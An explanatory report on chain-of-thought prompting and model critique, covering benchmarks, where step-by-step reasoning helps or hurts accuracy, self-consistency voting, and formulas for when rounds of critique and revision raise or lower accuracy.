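# Model critique and chain-of-thought prompting as ways to make language models more reliable

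## What are chain-of-thought prompting and model critique?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, picks one partly at random, and adds it to the text, so the same question can get different answers. Chain-of-thought prompting and model critique are two ways to get more reliable answers, usually without retraining the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. In model critique, the same model or another one looks for faults in an existing answer, usually so that it can be corrected.

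A wrong answer from a language model tends to read as well as a right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, all of them wrong because the birthday is in autumn. They attribute such errors partly to grading. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

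Researchers nevertheless measure reliability mostly in this right-or-wrong way. They collect questions with known answers, run the model on them and report accuracy, the share it gets right. Results vary from run to run, so careful evaluators average over several. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek drew 64 answers to each question from one mathematics contest and reported the average share correct. A right answer reached through bad reasoning still counts as fully correct.

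*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term chain of thought for a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues put a few solved examples into the prompt with the working shown, using eight for most of the arithmetic tests. The model then imitates the format and shows its own working on the new question. The instruction "Let's think step by step", without any examples, can have the same effect. The practice is older than the term, as the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* on gwern.net lists posts from 2020 by users who had the early model GPT-3 write out an internal monologue.

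A reasoning model produces a long chain of thought without being asked because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more likely). DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, made 16 attempts at each training question, and a program rewarded those with a correct final answer in the required format. The reward did not depend on the steps in between. During training, the responses grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. A reasoning model therefore does some checking of its work before it answers. In this report, critique means checking that starts once there is an answer to examine.

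The writer is the model that produces that answer, and the critic is the model that examines it and reports faults, gives a verdict, or both. In self-critique, one model fills both roles under different prompts, while in cross-critique the critic is a different model. Outside feedback is information that does not come from a model's own judgement, such as test results, a retrieved document or a proof checker's verdict. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), makes much the same distinctions and identifies a typical failure for each source of critique. A self-critic shares the writer's blind spots, and several models in discussion may share one another's. A test result is accurate, but the model that reads it may still misjudge why the test failed.

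A second look at an answer may help, even from the model that made the mistake. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, noted that a model writing token by token had no mechanism for correcting its own errors, so a solution that went wrong early seldom recovered. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave wrong answers and defended them with false claims, but when asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%.

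In theory, checking text also looks easier than generating it. Kalai and colleagues proved that a newly pretrained model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when the same probabilities are used to classify statements as valid or erroneous. But that classification test draws its errors evenly from all plausible errors. A model that critiques its own output has a harder task, because the errors it must catch are the ones to which it assigned higher probabilities.

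### The loop on one word problem

Wei and colleagues illustrated chain-of-thought prompting with a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The answer is 9, but without a chain of thought, the model in their illustration answered 27. The following critiques of 27 as a draft answer are invented examples, not recorded output.

1. Draft. The writer answers 27.
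2. Critique. The critic receives the question, the draft and an instruction to look for faults. It reports that 27 cannot be right, since more apples left the kitchen than came in, and that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.
3. Revision. The writer receives the question, its draft and the critique, and writes a new answer, 9.
4. Stopping rule. The critic examines the new answer. If it reports no fault, the loop ends and 9 is the final answer. Otherwise another round follows, up to some fixed limit.

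Now suppose the writer had used a chain of thought and got 9 on the first attempt. The critic generates the objection that "6 more" means six more than the 20 apples used for lunch, so the cafeteria bought 26. The writer revises its answer to 3 + 26 = 29. In the next round the critic repeats the misreading and produces no objection, so the loop stops at 29. When critique and revision turn a correct answer into a wrong one, the result is called a regression.

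The two critiques look alike. Each points to a specific step, shows its arithmetic and proposes a number, and the writer has no answer key to check them against. If the writer accepts every objection, it fixes one error and introduces another. If it rejects them all, nothing changes and the computation spent on critique is wasted. The critic can also wrongly approve the 27, which ends the loop before anything has changed.

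### Revising, choosing and advising

A critic can also choose among several answers instead of guiding a revision. Cobbe and colleagues had one model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model to estimate the probability that each was correct. The system returned the solution with the highest estimate. A critic whose verdict or score is used to accept, reject or choose answers is called a verifier. Because a verifier doesn't rewrite solutions, this method can return a correct answer only if the first model produced one, and it may still choose a wrong answer that scores higher. With their smaller model, accuracy rose as the number of solutions increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, which are more likely to appear in a larger set.

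The third use is to advise a person, who decides what to do about the critique. For example, a programmer might go through a list of suspected bugs before approving a change. A false objection wastes the reader's time, but it does further harm only if it convinces them. The qualities a critic needs depend on how its critique will be used. A score is enough for choosing between answers, but it gives a writer little help, and a person who gets ten false alarms for every real fault will probably stop reading.

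### From Constitutional AI to Self-Refine

The critique-and-revise loop became widely known through *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a project at the AI company Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. In their example, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its last response. It writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law. After a second instruction to rewrite the response without the harmful content, it advises against the idea.

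The team then deleted the critique and attached the revised response to the original prompt. The result had the same form as the original exchange, so they could repeat the procedure on it. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, and in each round they picked one of 16 written principles at random to guide the critique and revision. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, which they fixed by showing it examples of both. Finally, they trained a model on the revisions. Since the loop only produced training data, users did not have to wait for it to run. In a later stage, a model chose which of two responses better fit a principle, in some runs after reasoning step by step, and the team used these choices as further training data.

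Bai and colleagues found that even their largest model often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms, though the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. When they left the critique out and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse and large ones about equally well. A sloppy criticism can still improve the text, probably because many different rewrites of the wifi answer would be acceptable, whereas the apple problem has only one right answer. Scores for helpfulness also fell as those for harmlessness rose.

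Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned the loop into a general method for improving an answer on the spot. It needs one model M, three prompts (for the draft, the feedback and the refinement) and no training. Write x for the input and ‖ for joining pieces of text:

- Draft: y₀ = M(p_draft ‖ x).
- Feedback, for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on: fbₜ = M(p_feedback ‖ x ‖ yₜ).
- Stop test: if the feedback contains a stop signal, or t has reached the limit, return yₜ.
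- Refinement: otherwise yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ), and back to the feedback step.

The refinement prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The example feedback in the prompts names the phrase or line at fault and proposes a change. In the experiments, the loop ran for at most four rounds.

The team tried it on seven tasks. Three have a mechanical measure: the share of maths problems solved, of programs made faster, and of required words that appear in a sentence. The others depend on judgements of quality, for which the team used GPT-4 as well as human raters. These are the scores with GPT-4 as the model:

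| Task | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Solving maths word problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with up to 30 required words | 15.0 | 45.0 |

The gains are large except in maths, the only one of the seven tasks where each question has a single correct answer. GPT-4 had little room to improve in maths, but GPT-3.5 scored only 64.1% and still did not gain. The difficulty was finding the errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the maths problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three in four of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model whether its current answer was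 wrong, the gain rose above five points.

Madaan and colleagues' analysis of 35 failures in maths and code optimisation supports this. They traced 33% of the failures to feedback that put the error in the wrong place and 61% to feedback that proposed the wrong fix. In only 6%, the model received good feedback but revised its answer badly. The content of the feedback also mattered more than it had in Constitutional AI. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. So even if the loop works well on open-ended writing, it remains doubtful whether a model can correct its own reasoning.

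### The recurring benchmarks

Settling that doubt takes questions with known answers, and five sets of them turn up again and again in the experiments.

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built, holds about 8,500 school-level word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The maths row in the table above comes from it, and GPT-4's 92.9% shows how nearly exhausted it was by 2023.
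- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students, with 15 questions in three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is close to useless, but one question on a single paper is worth almost seven percentage points.
- MMLU-Pro, from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, from law to engineering. Most offer ten options instead of the usual four.
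- GPQA consists of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are meant to defeat a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the field scored 65% and skilled outsiders 34%, after more than half an hour online per question. Many experiments use only the 198 hardest, called GPQA Diamond.
- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so that evaluators can keep to problems newer than a model's training data. A program counts as correct if it passes every hidden test, about 17 per problem on average. In one variant the model also gets the error message or failing test from its first attempt and has to repair the program, which is the critique loop with outside feedback in the critic's place.

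## Does step-by-step reasoning make answers more reliable?

Step-by-step reasoning makes answers much more reliable on problems that require calculation or formal logic. On most other questions it adds little, and on some tasks it lowers accuracy. Many current models reason step by step even without being prompted to, so the value of the prompt is harder to measure than it was in 2022.

### Worked examples and a bare instruction

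In one of the examples that Wei and colleagues put in their prompts, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11. Their version also includes the reasoning that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11.

Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with about 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored worse than with ordinary prompts. Accuracy improved most on harder problems, while on one-step problems it barely improved or fell. Wei and colleagues also read 100 of the chains that Google's model LaMDA wrote for GSM8K problems. Of the 50 that ended in a correct answer, 48 were sound and two were right by luck. Of the 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost right, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and the rest seriously misunderstood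 the problem or were incoherent. A critic that could find small slips might therefore have helped fix nearly half of the wrong answers.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, did without the examples. They prompted the model twice. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote its reasoning. The second prompt contained the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed with a number. These are the percentages of problems that a version of GPT-3 solved on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic word problems:

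| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones, according to figures Kojima and colleagues quote.

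They found no such gain on commonsense questions. On one set, chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. On another, StrategyQA, it appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when they changed the phrase that draws out the final answer, the model scored 54.3% when answering directly and 52.3% with chain-of-thought prompting. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, so the 12.7% score probably meant that the model was not answering yes or no. The apparent 42-point gain depended on how the researchers obtained the direct answer, a problem that has since grown worse.

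### Why written steps help

The leading explanation is that writing out steps lets a model do more operations in sequence. These models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers, and they run the text through those layers once to produce each token. Each layer processes all parts of the text in parallel but needs the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another in a single pass. Written steps get around this limit because each token becomes input for the next pass. To answer the cafeteria problem directly, a model has to subtract 20 from 23 and add 6 in a single pass. If it first writes "23 − 20 = 3", it then only has to add 6 to 3.

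Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied transformers with a fixed number of layers in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that such a transformer, if it can write T steps before answering, can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) with T gates can solve. Without those steps, and with the same limited numerical precision, it can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain of thought adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input's length.

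Li and colleagues then trained transformers of different depths on four tasks. One was addition modulo a fixed number, which needs neither a deep network nor a chain of thought because its parts can be computed in parallel. The other three were serial. In repeated squaring, for example, each square depends on the one before. On these three tasks, transformers without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed altogether, while those with a chain of thought succeeded with few layers.

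A proof of this sort shows that a suitable network exists, and says nothing about whether ordinary training produces it. But three variations that Wei and colleagues tried on large models fit the explanation well:

- When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, accuracy stayed about where it was without a chain. The dots take up tokens but carry no intermediate result forward.
- When the reasoning came after the answer, it did not help either, since the answer could no longer draw on it.
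- When the model wrote only an equation, it improved on problems with one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where getting from the story to the equation is much of the difficulty.

Li and colleagues point out that worked examples can raise accuracy even if the steps in them are wrong, which fits the theory less well. The examples seem to work partly by getting the model to write steps, whatever those steps contain. The theory also doesn't imply that the written steps are faithful, meaning that they reflect what determined the answer.

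### Self-consistency

A single chain of thought can still go wrong at any step. Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced, replaces it with a vote:

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Sample several complete responses, with enough randomness that the reasoning varies.
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the final answer that occurs most often.

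With 40 responses per question, PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Accuracy on one set of commonsense questions rose only 1.7 points. The method needs no critic or extra training, but it requires 40 times as many responses. It also works only where the program can check whether two answers match, which excludes most essays.

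Wang and colleagues assumed that correct chains, however different, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of five is right if at least three samples are, which has probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right 68% of the time. With 41 samples, it would be right about 90% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half. For p = 0.4, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

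A model that scores 60% on a test may gain nothing from majority voting. Suppose each sample has a 90% chance of being correct on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. One sample per question averages 60%. The majority of five samples is right 99% of the time on the easy half and 16% on the hard half, which lowers the average slightly to 58%. If the model is always right on 60% of the questions and always makes the same mistake on the rest, no number of samples changes the score. The samples in these examples are independent once the question is fixed, but they share the model's tendency towards a particular mistake. Drawing more samples shows more clearly which answer the model favours, even when that answer is wrong.

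When a question has many possible answers, voting can pick the right one even if most samples are wrong. If a model answers the cafeteria problem correctly, with 9, 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among 27, 29 and 3, then 9 is the most likely winner. A wrong answer wins when enough samples agree on it, which can happen when the question is easy to misread in a particular way. This is one reason to vote across different models.

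Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to responses to which PaLM assigned a higher probability. With the probabilities adjusted for length, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, no better than with a plain count of the answers. PaLM had assigned nearly the same probability to all its responses, right or wrong, so agreement among the answers was a better guide to correctness than the model's probabilities.

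### Where the gains lie

By 2024 many researchers used chain-of-thought prompting for almost any kind of question. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, checked whether the results justified this. They collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers at three conferences that year. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Accuracy in all other categories combined was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

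They do not count that last difference as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. A fairer test would match compute by allowing each method the same number of model calls or tokens. The direct method could then use its share to generate several answers and vote among them, for instance.

Sprague and colleagues' own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. The largest gain on GSM8K was 66.9 points. On 13 datasets covering knowledge, commonsense and informal reasoning, only 59 of 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, and 26 of those came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which both contain a lot of mathematics. Questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response accounted for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU.

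One study separated planning from execution in maths and logic problems to find out which benefits from step-by-step reasoning. The model first turned the question into a plan, written as a short program or a set of logical formulas. Then the model either answered straight away or worked through the plan step by step, or a conventional program executed the plan. The model usually had to work through the plan to get most of the gain over answering without one, and the conventional program executed plans better than the model in most settings.

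This agrees with the serial-computation account. One of the commonsense questions asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. A model has to connect this with a waterfall in a single step, so there is no useful intermediate result to write down.

### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

People sometimes do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Psychologists have found that describing a face can make it harder to recognise afterwards. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used such findings to look for tasks where a chain of thought would hurt a model. They expected harm in three tasks, where the human difficulty comes from language itself rather than from a limit that models don't share, such as limited memory.

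In the first task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% with a chain of thought. Guessing would score 50%. The rules were hard to state but apparently easy to pick up from the examples. The second task was to find a person's face among five that all fitted the same description. All six models did worse with a chain of thought, though for one the drop was too small to rule out chance. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

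In the third task, the model had up to 15 passes through a list of ten vehicles to learn their labels by guessing and getting feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, and colour, which was unique to each vehicle, predicted it every time. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 with a chain of thought. In the chain-of-thought runs, it kept returning to the 80% rule, even though its prompt contained the correct label of every vehicle it had already seen.

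The reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of the letter strings, against 94.0% for GPT-4o without step-by-step reasoning. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost no accuracy on this task when it reasoned step by step. Liu and colleagues also tested three tasks where they did not expect reasoning to do harm. GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Liu and colleagues (2025) call the effects on these three tasks mixed in the final version of the paper. The comparison with people is a good way to find tasks where reasoning might harm a model's accuracy, but it doesn't establish whether it does.

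Accuracy often rises with the length of the chain of thought and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). One explanation, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes to Wu and colleagues, is that every extra step is another chance of error. They also found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable.

A link between long reasoning and wrong answers is weak evidence that the length causes the errors, since models write more about questions they find hard. On questions about what other people believe or intend, however, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that long deliberation went with failure and that capping reasoning tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the length itself partly caused the failures. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended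 reasoning helped models see past the literal meaning of a remark but hurt on some trick questions and everyday physics questions, where the first answer had sometimes been right.

### Whether the instruction still matters

The instruction to think step by step is largely redundant for reasoning models, because they have already been trained to do so. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) note in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the latest flagship models of three leading developers. Other models often reason without being asked. This complicates any test of the instruction, because the direct answers used for comparison may also contain step-by-step reasoning.

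Ariel and colleagues tested 29 models of up to 35 billion parameters, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off, under three conditions:

- Chain of thought. The prompt includes "Let's think step by step."
- Requested answer. The prompt asks for the final answer alone, without working.
- Forced answer. The researchers write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stop the model after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning.

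When the models were told to give only the final answer, 43% of their GSM8K answers still ran past 16 tokens, and most of these long answers contained a real reasoning step. A stricter instruction not to show any working "under any circumstances" reduced the share only to a third. With no instruction about working, the models answered every GSM8K question at length, so adding "Let's think step by step", the sentence that nearly quadrupled GPT-3's score in 2022, can't make much difference there.

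The most accurate model they tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship whose reasoning mode can still be switched off. On competition mathematics, the instruction raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The difference comes mostly from reasoning that slipped into the requested answers. If w is the share of requested answers that are long, and long answers do about as well as a full chain of thought, then

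gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers.

For Qwen4-Max, w was 0.79, which gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. So written reasoning still helped this model considerably, but prompting for it added little. The 16.0 may be somewhat too high, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disturb the answer in other ways.

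A prompt can still lower accuracy by suppressing the reasoning. Adding five examples that showed only questions and answers cut the share of long GSM8K answers from 44% to 4%, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points on average. When GPT-3 was current, examples of this kind had raised the score.

In 16 of 20 earlier published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, the model could still reason in its direct answer, so the reported gains from step-by-step reasoning may be too small. Sprague and colleagues did check that direct answers came early in the output, and their main conclusion probably stands. In the newer experiment, the median gain on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, was just 0.7 points.

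### Self-correction inside the chain of thought

Reasoning models also go back over their own steps much more than other models do. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, August 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models, from the same families where possible. GPT-4o labeled what happened in each of 15,282 responses, which came from 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Self-correction, where a model revises an earlier step or claim, appeared in 21 to 55% of the reasoning models' responses and in 3 to 15% of the others'. The reasoning models also expressed doubt and weighed alternatives much more often.

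To see whether such behaviour goes with correct answers, they calculated the "lift" of each behaviour b:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent).

Self-correction in text-only models had a lift of 12.4 points. Weighing alternatives had a lift of 1.0 point, and expressions of doubt had a lift of −13.9 points. The behaviours that reasoning models show more often are thus mostly poor signs of a right answer. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had a lift of 79.6 points and was no more common in reasoning models. This last figure may be too high, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling and may have judged the reasoning stronger when the model's answer was right.

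Lift is a correlation, and it can make self-correction look more or less useful than it is. A model has more to correct when a question is hard or when it has already made a mistake, so self-correction can look useless even when it helps. To remove the effect of difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 250 maths problems from two versions of one small model and compared responses to the same problem. In the reasoning version, responses with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than those without. In the ordinary version, the difference was 8 points. Among responses in which the judge had found at least one fault, those with self-correction were 39 points more likely to reach the right answer.

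The reasoning models sometimes made more mistakes than the ordinary models. On MMLU-Pro, 51% of their responses contained an invalid inference, against 41% for the ordinary models, but they recovered more often. On a set of maths problems, the reasoning models reached the right answer in 41% of the responses that contained a fault, compared with 18% for the ordinary models. The ordinary models did better on the logic benchmark LogiQA2, with 58.4% against 54.1%. They took more shortcuts there, which tended to work because quickly recognising an argument's form helps in answering the questions.

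The link between self-correction and right answers also weakened as models grew. In a family of models that read images as well as text, self-correction was associated with a 30.0-point gain in accuracy on maths questions at 2 billion parameters and a 5.9-point gain at 32 billion. The largest reasoning model still corrected itself in 61% of its responses.

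## When does a round of critique raise accuracy?

A round of critique raises accuracy when it changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. This depends on both the critic and how often the model's first answers were right. When most of them were right, there are few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil, so critique that helps a weak model can lower a strong model's accuracy.

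### The arithmetic of one round

Two probabilities describe a round. The keep rate, k, is the probability that a correct answer is still correct after critique and revision. The fix rate, f, is the probability that a wrong answer is correct afterwards. If the writer's accuracy is a, the final answer can be correct in two ways. Either the draft was correct and stayed correct, which has probability a × k, or the draft was wrong and the round fixed it, which has probability (1 − a) × f. By the law of total probability,

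new accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × f.

Subtracting the old accuracy gives

change = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − k).

The first term is the share of all answers that the round fixes, and the second is the share that regress. The round breaks even when the two are equal, and it gains when

f > (1 − k) × a / (1 − a).

The factor a / (1 − a) is the number of right drafts for each wrong one. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that it grows quickly, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. For a writer at 95%, a round that spoils 2% of the correct answers has to fix 38% of the wrong ones to break even. If it spoils more than one in 19 correct answers, it lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

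With a keep rate of 0.95 and a fix rate of 0.20, a test of 1,000 questions works out like this:

| Accuracy before | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 72.5% |
| 80% | 40 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 80.0% |
| 90% | 45 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 87.5% |

Whether revision raises accuracy depends partly on how many of a model's first answers were right. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy rose 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its first answers had been right. The 70B model changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy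 fell 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers had been right. It would have had to correct about 46% of its wrong answers to break even.

Many papers report only the accuracy before and after revision, so readers can't work out how often the model fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones. Reitich works through a test by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems and went from 191 right to 183. Only 9 of the original answers were wrong, so GPT-4 fixed between 0 and 9 answers and made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong. Its fix rate could therefore have been anything from 0 to 100%.

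### Repeated rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended the accounting to several rounds. They call the keep rate the confidence level and the fix rate the critique score, and they assume that both stay the same from round to round. There is then one accuracy, a\*, that a further round leaves unchanged. Setting the old and new accuracy equal gives a\* = a\* × k + (1 − a\*) × f, and therefore

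a\* = f / (1 − k + f).

In the example this is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. Now write aₜ for the accuracy after t rounds. Subtracting the equation for a\* from the equation for one round gives aₜ − a\* = (k − f)(aₜ₋₁ − a\*). Each round multiplies the distance from a\* by k − f, so

aₜ = a\* − (k − f)ᵗ × (a\* − a₀).

Here k − f is 0.75, and both writers move toward 80% accuracy. The writer that starts at 70% rises to 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.8% in the first three rounds, while the one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%, 85.6% and 84.2%. After ten rounds they are at 79.4% and 80.6%. Accuracy converges faster when k − f is smaller. When k − f is 0.9, 35% of the original distance between a writer's accuracy and its limit remains after ten rounds.

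The value a\* is usually called the ceiling, but that name only fits a writer whose accuracy starts below it. If the writer's accuracy starts above a\*, critique lowers it towards a\*. In this model, where k is larger than f, further rounds move accuracy in the same direction as the first, so if the first round lowered accuracy, more rounds will lower it further.

With a keep rate of 1, the ceiling is 100% for any fix rate above zero. A writer at 70% with a fix rate of 0.20 would reach 90% in five rounds. Yang and colleagues simulated this case by ending the revisions as soon as an answer was right, and accuracy climbed towards 100%. But knowing when to stop requires an answer key. A program that guessed at random among four options would also approach 100% eventually if someone told it each time that it was wrong.

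### Accepting and rejecting answers

A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers follows a different rule. Suppose it accepts a right answer with probability u and a wrong one with probability v. Of all the writer's answers, a share a × u are right and accepted, and a share (1 − a) × v are wrong and accepted. Dividing the first by the second gives Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted answer is right = a / (1 − a) × u / v.

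When a verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a general theory of combining unreliable problem-solvers around this result. For example, if a writer is right 70% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier accepts 630 of the 700 right ones and 90 of the 300 wrong ones. Accuracy among accepted answers is 630/720, or 87.5%. The odds of correctness have tripled from 7:3 to 7:1, because the verifier is three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

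This rule has no break-even point, because any verifier that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones raises accuracy among the answers it accepts, however strong the writer is. The system must then drop the rejected answers, replace them or hand them to someone else. In the example, the verifier rejects 280 answers, of which 70 were right. With a writer that is right 95% of the time, it would reject 130 answers, of which 95 were right.

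If the system sends the rejected answers back for revision, the break-even problem returns. *Self-Refine* and similar loops work this way, with the critic's approval as the stopping rule. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) treats the verifier's false acceptances and rejections separately from the reviser's repairs and damage. Let c be the probability that the writer gives a right answer again after a false rejection, and d the probability that it repairs a wrong answer after a justified one. For one round,

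k = u + (1 − u) × c, and f = (1 − v) × d.

With the verifier above, c = 0.5, and d = 0.3, the keep rate is 0.95 and the fix rate is 0.21, almost the same as in the first example. Suppose the writer's first answers are right 90% of the time. If the system keeps only the answers the verifier accepts, 96% of them are right. If the writer revises the rejected answers and the system keeps them all, accuracy falls to 87.6%. The better choice depends on whether the system is allowed to leave questions unanswered.

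### Tests of the multi-round formula

Yang and colleagues tested their formula with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight datasets that ranged from GSM8K to programming and general knowledge. They estimated the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single round, then used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy, which they averaged over five responses to each question. They also varied Llama3-8B's starting accuracy from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points by supplying the first answers, and accuracy converged to the same value each time. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point.

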